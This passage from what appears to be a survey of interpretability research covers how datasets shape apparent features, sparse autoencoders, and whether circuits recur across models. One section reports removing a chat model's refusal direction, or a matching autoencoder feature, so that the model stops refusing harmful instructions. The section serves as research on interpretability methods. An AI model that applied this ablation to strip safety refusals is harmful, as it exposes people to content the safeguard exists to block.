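|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | No | 50,257 | Early MLPs |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 512 | Yes | 128,256 | Early MLPs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | Yes | 128,256 | Early MLPs |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | Yes | 151,936 | Early attention |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | Yes | 152,064 | Early attention |

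Both Qwen models have MLP widths between those of the two Llamas. One Qwen model has fewer heads than the other three models, and one has more. Only vocabulary size separates the groups, but Llama's is much closer to Qwen's than to GPT-2's. Qwen2.5 also adds learned constants to its queries, keys and values, which Llama does not, but the comparison omits this difference. GPT-2 adds them too, so they can't be the whole explanation either.

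The exceptions also make architecture an unlikely cause. Results differed among models of the same design, depending on their size or the test, so design alone does not determine the result. GPT-2 Large has the same design as GPT-2 XL with fewer layers and smaller vectors, yet restoring its early attention had a clear effect. Llama 3.2 3B behaved like the other Llamas in the restoration test, but in the third test its score fell when Choe and colleagues blocked early attention.

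The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. The one based on Llama behaved like Llama. Those based on Qwen mostly behaved like Qwen, although the 7B version gave inconsistent results in the third test. The cause of the difference is therefore already present after the original pretraining and largely survives later training. Counting these models, eight of the 17 descend from Qwen2.5, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

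That leaves the training data, the optimizer settings and the seed as the main possible causes. Training one small Llama-style network on two different datasets, with several seeds for each, would show whether the data alone can shift the effect from MLPs to attention.

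## Features that depend on a dataset

Training data may explain why Qwen and GPT-2 seem to recall facts differently. Data can also determine which *features* researchers find in a model. A feature here is a neuron or a direction in the hidden state that appears to represent something, such as song titles or harmful requests.

Three datasets can each produce an apparent feature. One is the text the model learned from. A feature that comes from this text is really in the model, but a model with other training data may lack it. Another is the text used to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's hidden states as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary. This text affects which of the model's features the dictionary includes. The last is the text on which a researcher looks to see when a feature is active, and a pattern that comes from there may not be in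 the model at all. (The usernames from r/counting came from yet another dataset, the tokenizer's.)

### Three meanings for one BERT neuron

A common way to interpret a neuron is to run many sentences through the model and read the ones that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT base in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They represented each sentence by the final vector of the classification token and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron.

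Among Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what particular songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset suggested a clear but different interpretation of the neuron.

To measure how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected sets of ten sentences from four corpora totaling 624,712 sentences. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on a neuron, some contained those with the highest values along a randomly chosen direction, and some were random draws. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

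| Ten sentences | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is hardly any evidence that a neuron has its own meaning. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora, but that average comes from only 25 sets. The full test covered only BERT's last layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

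Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be near each other and have something in common. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

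The first two causes are enough to produce the illusion. Suppose questions about songs score about 0.9 along some direction, dated events 0.8 and small gestures 0.7. If each corpus contains only one of these groups, the direction will seem to mean something different in each corpus. Pooling the corpora wouldn't help, because the top ten sentences would then all be about songs.

A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places. But the illusion remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these sentences.

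BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each corpus into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. It did for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four corpora, but this is still well above the 0.06% or so expected from the single-corpus rates if trends in different corpora were unrelated. The words with the most consistent trends were mostly common ones, such as "can", "is" and "was".

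The dataset used to examine a feature can also make it seem more specific than it is. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a neuron that seemed to detect horse racing. When researchers generated new contexts for it, they found that it responded to racing in general.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known feature attributed to training data comes from a recurrent network that predates the transformers studied in the rest of this field. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time and updates a running state. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte, but one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

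A threshold on this single unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model had kept. When they fixed the unit at +1 or −1 during generation, the model produced mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively.

*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested the first conclusion by deleting the unit from the classifier's input. The table gives accuracy on four sets of reviews.

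| Input to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The network had therefore spread information about sentiment over many units.

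That refutes the claim that one neuron holds nearly everything, but the neuron is still remarkable, since a single number did almost as well as 100. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the input to a separate classifier and did not change the network itself, so their result doesn't conflict with the evidence that the neuron affects what the network writes.

The neuron's accuracy depended partly on where Radford and colleagues read it. They used the network's state at the end of the review, which the last words affect most. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every text in the Stanford data, the accuracy of a classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text stayed at about 89%.

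Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network and found a similar neuron with the opposite sign, as Nvidia had in its own reproduction. The neuron is therefore not a single-model quirk, but it may well be recipe-dependent, because a model can predict the next words of a review much more easily if it tracks whether the reviewer is pleased.

Radford and colleagues had chosen the reviews for their similarity to the task, and they reported weaker results elsewhere. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by only a little over one point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. They suggested that hospitality and atmosphere matter on Yelp but hardly appear in product reviews. Their model also did worse than an older one trained on novels at judging the similarity of image captions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". These results concern the whole network, so they are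 only indirect evidence about the neuron. A direct test would be to train the same network on Wikipedia or novels and look for a sentiment neuron.

Later researchers found directions for sentiment in general-purpose language models too. Representing sentiment is therefore more general than having one prominent neuron for it.

### Dog breeds, DNA and encoded data

Image networks show the effect of training data more plainly. About 120 of the 1,000 categories in the usual ImageNet training set are dog breeds, and networks trained on it have many neurons for dog heads, snouts and fur. These neurons would be of little use for classifying furniture, so their number reflects the contents of ImageNet more than how vision works in general.

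The Pile contains a lot of source code and scientific text. In a one-layer transformer trained on the Pile, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits). When they enlarged the dictionary, the base64 feature split into three, one of which was active on single digits. The tokenizer explains this split, because if "78" is a single vocabulary entry, a "7" by itself implies that the next token is not "8".

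The DNA and base64 features both had close matches in a second model trained from a different seed, with activation correlations of 0.92 for DNA and 0.85 for base64. The features are therefore unlikely to be quirks of one model, but they could still depend on the training data, which was the same for both models. An earlier model with a different design and somewhat different data also had a base64 neuron, which is better evidence on that question. The base64 feature may well be common in models trained on web pages and code, but it would be of no use to a model trained only on novels.

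### A refusal feature that appears with chat data

An autoencoder converts a hidden state x into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In the standard version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

averaged over the autoencoder's training text. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps the number of active features small. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature.

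The average is what makes the dictionary depend on the text. Suppose a feature would be active on a share *p* of the tokens, and that each time it lowers the error by *g* and adds *c* to the penalty. Including it improves the average loss by

p (g − c)

If the end of a harmful request occurs at one token in 10 million on the web and one in 10,000 in chats, a feature for it reduces an autoencoder's average reconstruction error 1,000 times as much on chats as on web text. The dictionary has a limited number of entries, so common features displace rare ones.

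An experiment with artificial data supports this reasoning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built vectors from 3,200 known features that occurred at widely varying rates, and gave each autoencoder the same number of dictionary entries. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features. The fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were among the most frequent.

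The clearest case in a real model concerns refusal. Researchers can compute a *refusal direction* for a chat model without an autoencoder, by subtracting the average hidden state after harmless requests from the average after harmful ones. In 2024, a group tested whether autoencoders could recover this direction in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two autoencoders with identical settings, one on 400 million tokens from the Pile and the other on 400 million tokens from chatbot conversations.

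| | Trained on the Pile | Trained on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained on the Pile | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Variance explained on chats | 75.4% | 81.2% |
| Content of the feature closest to the refusal direction | Harmful topics in general | The end of a harmful request |

Each autoencoder did only about six points better on its own kind of text, but the difference was large for the refusal direction. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to approximate that direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder did.

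The group also tested what each feature does. They took the closest feature's direction d, scaled to length one, and removed it from every hidden state h:

h ← h − (h · d) d

They then gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat autoencoder's feature stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction. Removing the Pile autoencoder's feature was less effective.

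The autoencoder's training data mattered more than which version of Qwen it was trained on. An autoencoder trained on the base model, which had no chat training, using chat data recovered the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model using the Pile. A feature's absence from an autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. The comparison covers one small model, with a single autoencoder for each combination of model version and dataset, and a much larger dictionary trained on the Pile might also have found the refusal feature.

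Specialised text is not always better. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that training autoencoders on text far from what the model has learned produces "fake features", so they trained theirs on text the model had generated itself. In five of seven models, these autoencoders had fewer fake features than ones trained on web text. But Cho and colleagues count a feature as fake if it is active on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens, and this test may just identify features that are active almost everywhere.

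Cho and colleagues also compared how many features two autoencoders share when only their seeds differ. This share can be low whatever the training text, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports 30% in one case. In Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated and 13% when trained on one instruction dataset. Self-generated text led to less overlap than ordinary web text in four of five models. Cho and colleagues think web text is diverse enough to cover what these models know. The best training text seems to depend on the purpose, since broad text gives a more repeatable dictionary and specialised text helps to find a rare concept.

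### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Text has so much structure that an autoencoder might find sensible features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random parameters. One version matched the mean and variance of each original matrix, another also kept the trained embeddings, and a third was Pythia's own snapshot from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, even when the same token occurred again.

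They scored features with a common automatic method. A language model reads examples of text on which a feature is active, writes a description, and then uses it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activate the feature. In Pythia 6.9B, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions scored lower.

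A random network can produce such features because it still treats the same token consistently. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer W turns it into

Wx = (WD) z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an autoencoder can still recover them. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with a nonlinear function can preserve this kind of structure or increase it. They did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

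The features themselves differed more than their scores. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token and 4 for one that responds equally to 16. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed lower, and many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

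Most defenders of autoencoders accepted the result but disputed how much it implies. The discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that several interpretability researchers considered the new results valid but attributed them partly to the scoring method. Single-token features get high scores because a description like "active on the token 'span'" is easy to write and check. A 2023 study had already run the random-weights control on a one-layer transformer, and its automatic scores did distinguish the trained network from the random one.

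Heap and colleagues agree with much of this. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title is about the metrics. They say they are not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They cite a chess experiment in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. In language, a word is often already a concept, so a network that merely passes words along will seem to contain concepts. A fork in chess, however, is a relation between several pieces, and no single input token represents it.

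The random-transformer control supports a more basic objection in Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. An autoencoder trained only on hidden states will find whatever features help describe their statistics, which may not be the features the model's later layers use. In a random transformer, an autoencoder can still find describable features, even though the model has no learned computation that could use them.

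Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite control, keeping the trained model, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and randomizing part of the autoencoder. When they fixed every dictionary direction at a random value, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, so learning the directions helps. But in another type, the random dictionary matched the trained one at 0.70 on a test of how well the best single feature identifies a concept, such as a text's topic. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance.

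Their headline result, that random baselines nearly match trained autoencoders on every measure, relies on a looser baseline. In this baseline, each direction could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, which allows a lot of learning. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. Turning it towards that feature as far as the rule allows raises the cosine to about 0.62. The resulting dictionary is rough but far from random, and the near-match shows that the measures are too lenient to distinguish it from a good one.

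### Checks for each dataset

To check whether an interpretation depends on the viewing data, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing it on several corpora. It is best to read the top sentences from each corpus separately and compare them with those for random directions. It also helps to read examples from the whole range of activation, because a feature can look consistent at its highest values but respond to unrelated text at lower ones. Newly written examples can show whether an interpretation is too narrow, as with the racing neuron.

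Ideally, researchers would test whether a feature comes from the training data by training the same network on different text. This is practical for small models. For large models whose training data is public, researchers can at least search the data to see how often the relevant text occurs. Researchers who claim that one neuron holds most of the information about something also need to run Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion test.

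If an autoencoder seems to lack a feature, researchers can follow the refusal experiment by computing the direction from labelled examples and checking whether the dictionary can reproduce it. If it can't, they can train another autoencoder on text from the relevant domain, which takes little compute. Any feature they find must also work on other data for the same concept. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this with several datasets about whether a question is answerable, and found that simple probes on the residual stream outperformed features from Gemma 2 autoencoders.

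Researchers who report high scores for feature descriptions should also report scores for a randomized model, along with a measure such as token entropy that separates single-token features from more abstract ones. Korznikov and colleagues propose their partly random autoencoders as a baseline that any new design should clearly beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for baselines beyond autoencoders as well. It is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, and it warns that even causal experiments can yield plausible explanations of random networks. An experiment that changes a feature and observes a change in the output therefore needs a comparison, such as an equally large change along a random direction.

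## How researchers test whether a finding is general

Researchers can test whether an interpretation holds within one model by checking it on several datasets, but few also test it in other models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single point in training. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it, or whether a GPT-2 small trained from another seed would.

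The table lists five tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds | The finding is not an accident of one training run | Whether it depends on the recipe, data or design |
| Other sizes | It holds over a range of sizes in one family | The same, plus any settings that change along with size |
| Other families | It survives several differences at once | Causes that all the families share |
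| Retraining with one factor changed | The factor does or doesn't matter in this setup | Other factors and other scales |
| Proof from stated assumptions | It holds in every model that meets the assumptions | Whether real models meet them |

### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott ran the seed test on previous-token heads. If A(i, j) is the attention that a head at position *i* gives to position *j*, the head's score on a sentence of *n* tokens is

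R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i = 2 to n

Trott scored attention heads on how much they attend to the previous token. A head that always attends only to that token scores 1. He took nine seeds at each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ran them on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. He did this at 16 points in training and recorded the highest-scoring head each time.

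Strong previous-token attention appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with only the training step as input, had an R² of 0.95. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

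The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, middle layers had only a weak tendency to score highest.

The models agree on timing, but the measurement is coarse. Pythia's snapshots around the onset come from steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so a head that formed at step 600 would look the same as one that formed at step 950. All 36 models also followed one training recipe, which may set the timing. The score measures where a head attends, and Trott acknowledges that this doesn't show that the model uses the head for anything.

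Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used a harder task and also found that behavior was more consistent across seeds than the position of attention heads. They compared the vectors for an ambiguous word in phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and measured how well the distances between them predicted human judgments of how related the two meanings are. In all nine seeds of Pythia 14M, the accuracy of these predictions changed sharply at about the same steps. Attention from the ambiguous word to the word before it also changed sharply at about the same steps, mostly between 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the preceding word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

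In the main release of Pythia 14M, Rivière and Trott also disabled two such heads in layer 3, and the model got worse at telling the meanings apart. They did not repeat this test in the other seeds, so it remains untested whether the layer 4 heads have the same function.

It is also unclear whether the order of the training data varied between these runs. Rivière and Trott describe it as identical, but *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the 45 additional training runs, mentions different data orders. If the order did vary, the agreement in timing is more impressive, and the move between layers could come from the data order as well as the starting parameters.

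### Five ways for two circuits to match

Results like these are hard to summarize as "the same circuit" or "a different circuit". Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in two models can correspond.

| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they | Previous-token heads in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the same job | Same attention pattern, job not tested |
| Developmental | Form at similar points in training | Strong agreement |
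| Positional | Sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Weak agreement |
| Relational | Connect to other components in the same way | Not tested |
| Configurational | Occupy similar regions of the space of parameters or activations | Not tested |

Trott considers only the functional axis necessary, since two systems can do the same job in different ways. The other axes make a match more convincing and show how far it extends. Induction heads are similar across models on the first four axes. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times, tend to be at similar relative depths, and by definition work with a previous-token head. They are also obviously useful for predicting text, and Trott suggests looking for general mechanisms among such components.

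### Neurons that recur and features that don't

Individual neurons match across models much less often than head types do. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that Stanford had trained from different random seeds. They chose this comparison because changing the seed is probably the smallest change one can make to a model, so the similarity between seeds should be roughly the most one can expect after any larger change.

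For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by chance. So they repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

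"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" classifies a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though there is no principled threshold. By this definition, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 1.3% in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

The few universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to the letter by itself and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to places in Canada or to any token that followed a comma. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five GPT-2 models, more than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal later in training, and removing them raised the loss significantly.

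Two models could contain the same feature spread over different sets of neurons, and a neuron-by-neuron search would miss it, so the low percentages don't show that the seeds learned different things. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. They also found a broader pattern in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium and, with little difference, in five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. From about the middle of the network, more and more neurons raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years. In the last layers, neurons that lower such scores outnumber them.

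Sparse autoencoders, which were meant to provide a better unit of analysis than neurons, can also learn different features when the random seed changes. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the autoencoders' starting values differed. An algorithm paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, once using their encoder directions and once using their decoder directions. A pair counted as shared if both matchings produced it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

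By this measure, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer type used for these figures. The unmatched features were often meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other dictionary had an unrelated description.

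Both autoencoders were trained on the same model, so the model can't be the source of the difference. Researchers who compare the dictionaries of two models therefore first need to know how much two dictionaries of one model differ. If two models shared 40% of their features by a similar measure, that wouldn't be evidence that the models themselves were different.

Researchers need the same control when they study circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced one network's behavior equally well and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), discovery methods can find circuits in one model that differ in structure but carry out the same computation. So two research groups could study identical copies of a model, publish different circuits, and seem to have found a difference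 between models.

### How much nine seeds can rule out

Suppose that a share *p* of all possible seeds would produce a model without a certain pattern. The chance that *n* randomly chosen seeds all show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest exception rate that *n* agreeing seeds fail to rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a finding holds in all nine seeds tested, more than a quarter of seeds could still be exceptions. The 95% upper confidence bound on the exception rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or about 0.28.

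| Seeds, all in agreement | Highest exception rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 6% |

The 25 seeds that the Pythia team priced at about $10 million would thus still allow an exception rate as high as one in nine. Pooling Trott's 36 models lowers that limit to 8%, but the figure applies to an even mixture of four small Pythia models, not to any one of them.

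The limit applies to claims that something always happens. Nine seeds are enough for a decent estimate of a typical value, such as the step at which a head forms. They can also refute an "always" claim, since one clear exception is enough. But very small samples can miss even common variation. If a head forms in layer 3 half the time and in layer 4 half the time, the probability that three seeds all give the same layer is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%.

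### Larger models and other families

Testing other sizes usually takes less compute than training more seeds, because developers tend to release several sizes at once. Biderman, Khan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Curt Tigges and others that followed several circuits through training in Pythia models of different sizes. The high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the components that carried them out varied.

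A larger model can also do a job more flexibly. In Pythia 14M, the heads that connected "lamb" to "marinated" mostly failed when Rivière and Trott changed the sentence, for instance by writing "friendly sort of lamb" or by making a verb the clue. Some heads in Pythia 410M handled both changes. But disabling six of its best heads had about one thirtieth of the effect seen in the small model, perhaps because it has 384 heads instead of 24 and several of them do overlapping work. The attention patterns suggest that the larger model's heads are better at the job but easier to replace. An experimenter who measured only the effect of disabling them would conclude that these heads matter less in larger models.

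Two model sizes are too few to show a trend. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, because the share was lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. But it was just as low in Pythia 160M, which has the same depth and width as GPT-2 small, so GPT-2 small may be unusual. Several earlier patterns also changed irregularly with size, including the damage from zeroing massive activations in Gemma 3 and the oscillations in OPT's position vectors.

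Testing a finding on other model families changes more things at once, so a pattern that appears in them too is more likely to be general. How much more likely depends on what the families have in common. If ten families were all trained with Adam, a pattern caused by Adam would appear in all ten, just as a general property of transformers would. Testing one model trained with a different optimizer would do more to distinguish these two explanations than testing ten more trained with Adam.

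Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that resemble each other. For estimating an average, *n* results with a typical correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four families are worth 1.6 and ten are worth 1.8. No number of families would be worth more than 2. Nobody has measured the real correlation between model families, and it will differ from one finding to another. But so many developers copy each other's tokenizers, data and training settings that it is unlikely to be near zero.

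The shared factor can also be in the researchers' tools. One group used a public collection of autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and reported good agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the positive result probably depended on that shared seed.

Language is another shared factor. When developers describe their training data, it is often at least 90% English, yet papers usually present their conclusions as applying to language models in general. Biderman, Khan and colleagues ask researchers to state which kinds of variation they are ignoring, including language. Averaging over seeds, for example, treats the differences between seeds as noise.

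### Changing one factor, and proving the rest

Retraining a model with one change is the most direct way to find a cause. The retraining experiments on massive activations and on 8-bit conversion both overturned explanations that had seemed convincing when researchers had studied only released models.

Most such experiments train only one model per setting, which is risky when the outcome varies between seeds. Suppose a researcher trains Pythia 14M once with dropout and once without, to see whether dropout affects where the "lamb" head forms. If the head is equally likely to form in layer 3 or layer 4 in each run, the two runs will differ half the time even if dropout has no effect. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite evidence that this problem is worst when a model is only just able to learn a skill. At that point, seeds fall into distinct groups that generalize differently. A difference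 between settings therefore counts as evidence only if it is clearly larger than the difference between seeds.

A stricter test is to predict the result before training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues note that AI researchers rarely do this except for a model's overall loss, which they can forecast fairly well from its size and computing budget. They cite Darwin as an example of good practice. In 1862 he saw an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue to match, which naturalists found more than four decades later. AI researchers could similarly predict which layers of a new model will contain massive activations, or how many glitch tokens it will have, before training it.

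A proof covers models that nobody has trained yet, provided they meet its assumptions. Those assumptions can be restrictive, as in the theorem that some tasks require an attention sink. Proving that a mechanism would solve a task is much easier than proving that every successful network must use it, but the easier proof doesn't establish what any trained network does.

### The dispute over universality

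Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. Their evidence came from image networks, many of which have curve detectors in their early layers. In a passage that Trott quotes, they wrote that if the strongest form of the idea held, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it when they studied a new model. If the idea were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

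The best-known test used a task simple enough for the researchers to know exactly what the network might learn. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network must name the single reordering that has the same effect as the two combined.

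Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix ρ and then work in three steps:

1. Turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score every possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹).

If c is the right answer, the matrix in the last step is the identity, and the trace is at its maximum. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for some whole number *k*.

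A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and a network can use any combination that distinguishes all the answers. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the five-object group with different seeds. Most learned two sets, typically the same two, but others learned different sets or more than two. The networks did not reliably learn the simplest or most efficient set. In tests on seven groups, transformers consistently learned fewer sets than plain feed-forward networks, although the transformers had more parameters.

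Chughtai and colleagues call this mixed evidence. It supports *weak universality*, the idea that networks follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily, but it counts against *strong universality*, which would require the same features and circuits in every similarly trained model. They conclude that analysing one network is not enough to understand how networks in general do the task.

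Even the shared algorithm is in dispute. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects and concluded that they use a different algorithm, based on smaller groups contained within the full one. One of the two analyses may be wrong, or both may describe the same computation in different terms. Researchers still disagree about what the networks have in common, even though the task is small enough for them to inspect every parameter, so similar claims about language models deserve at least as much caution.

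Other apparent counterexamples have weakened. A 2023 study reported that networks trained on clock addition learn separate circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that these circuits have equivalent geometry, and argues that universality may be true. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes a related proposal for language models, based on a two-layer transformer and Pythia 70M. Features in models trained from two different seeds point in different directions, but a single rotation of the whole space aligns them, so the angles between features are the same in both models. If that is right, methods based on activations should transfer between seeds after the rotation, while those based on individual parameters should do so less well.

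Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two networks can match: their outputs, the steps that produce those outputs, the information the networks hold, and the jobs their individual components do. In the group experiments, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks followed the same steps but differed in the details. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticizes the literature for treating universality as one yes-or-no question, and divides it into several questions with different answers.

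*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model might not carry over to others.

### Studying one model for its own sake

Some researchers think studying a single model in depth is worthwhile even if it never yields a general law. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) draws on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between fields that look for general laws, as physics mostly does, and fields that describe particular cases, as history does. Biology is often closer to history. A science can do both, but a long catalogue of cases may explain little of what it describes.

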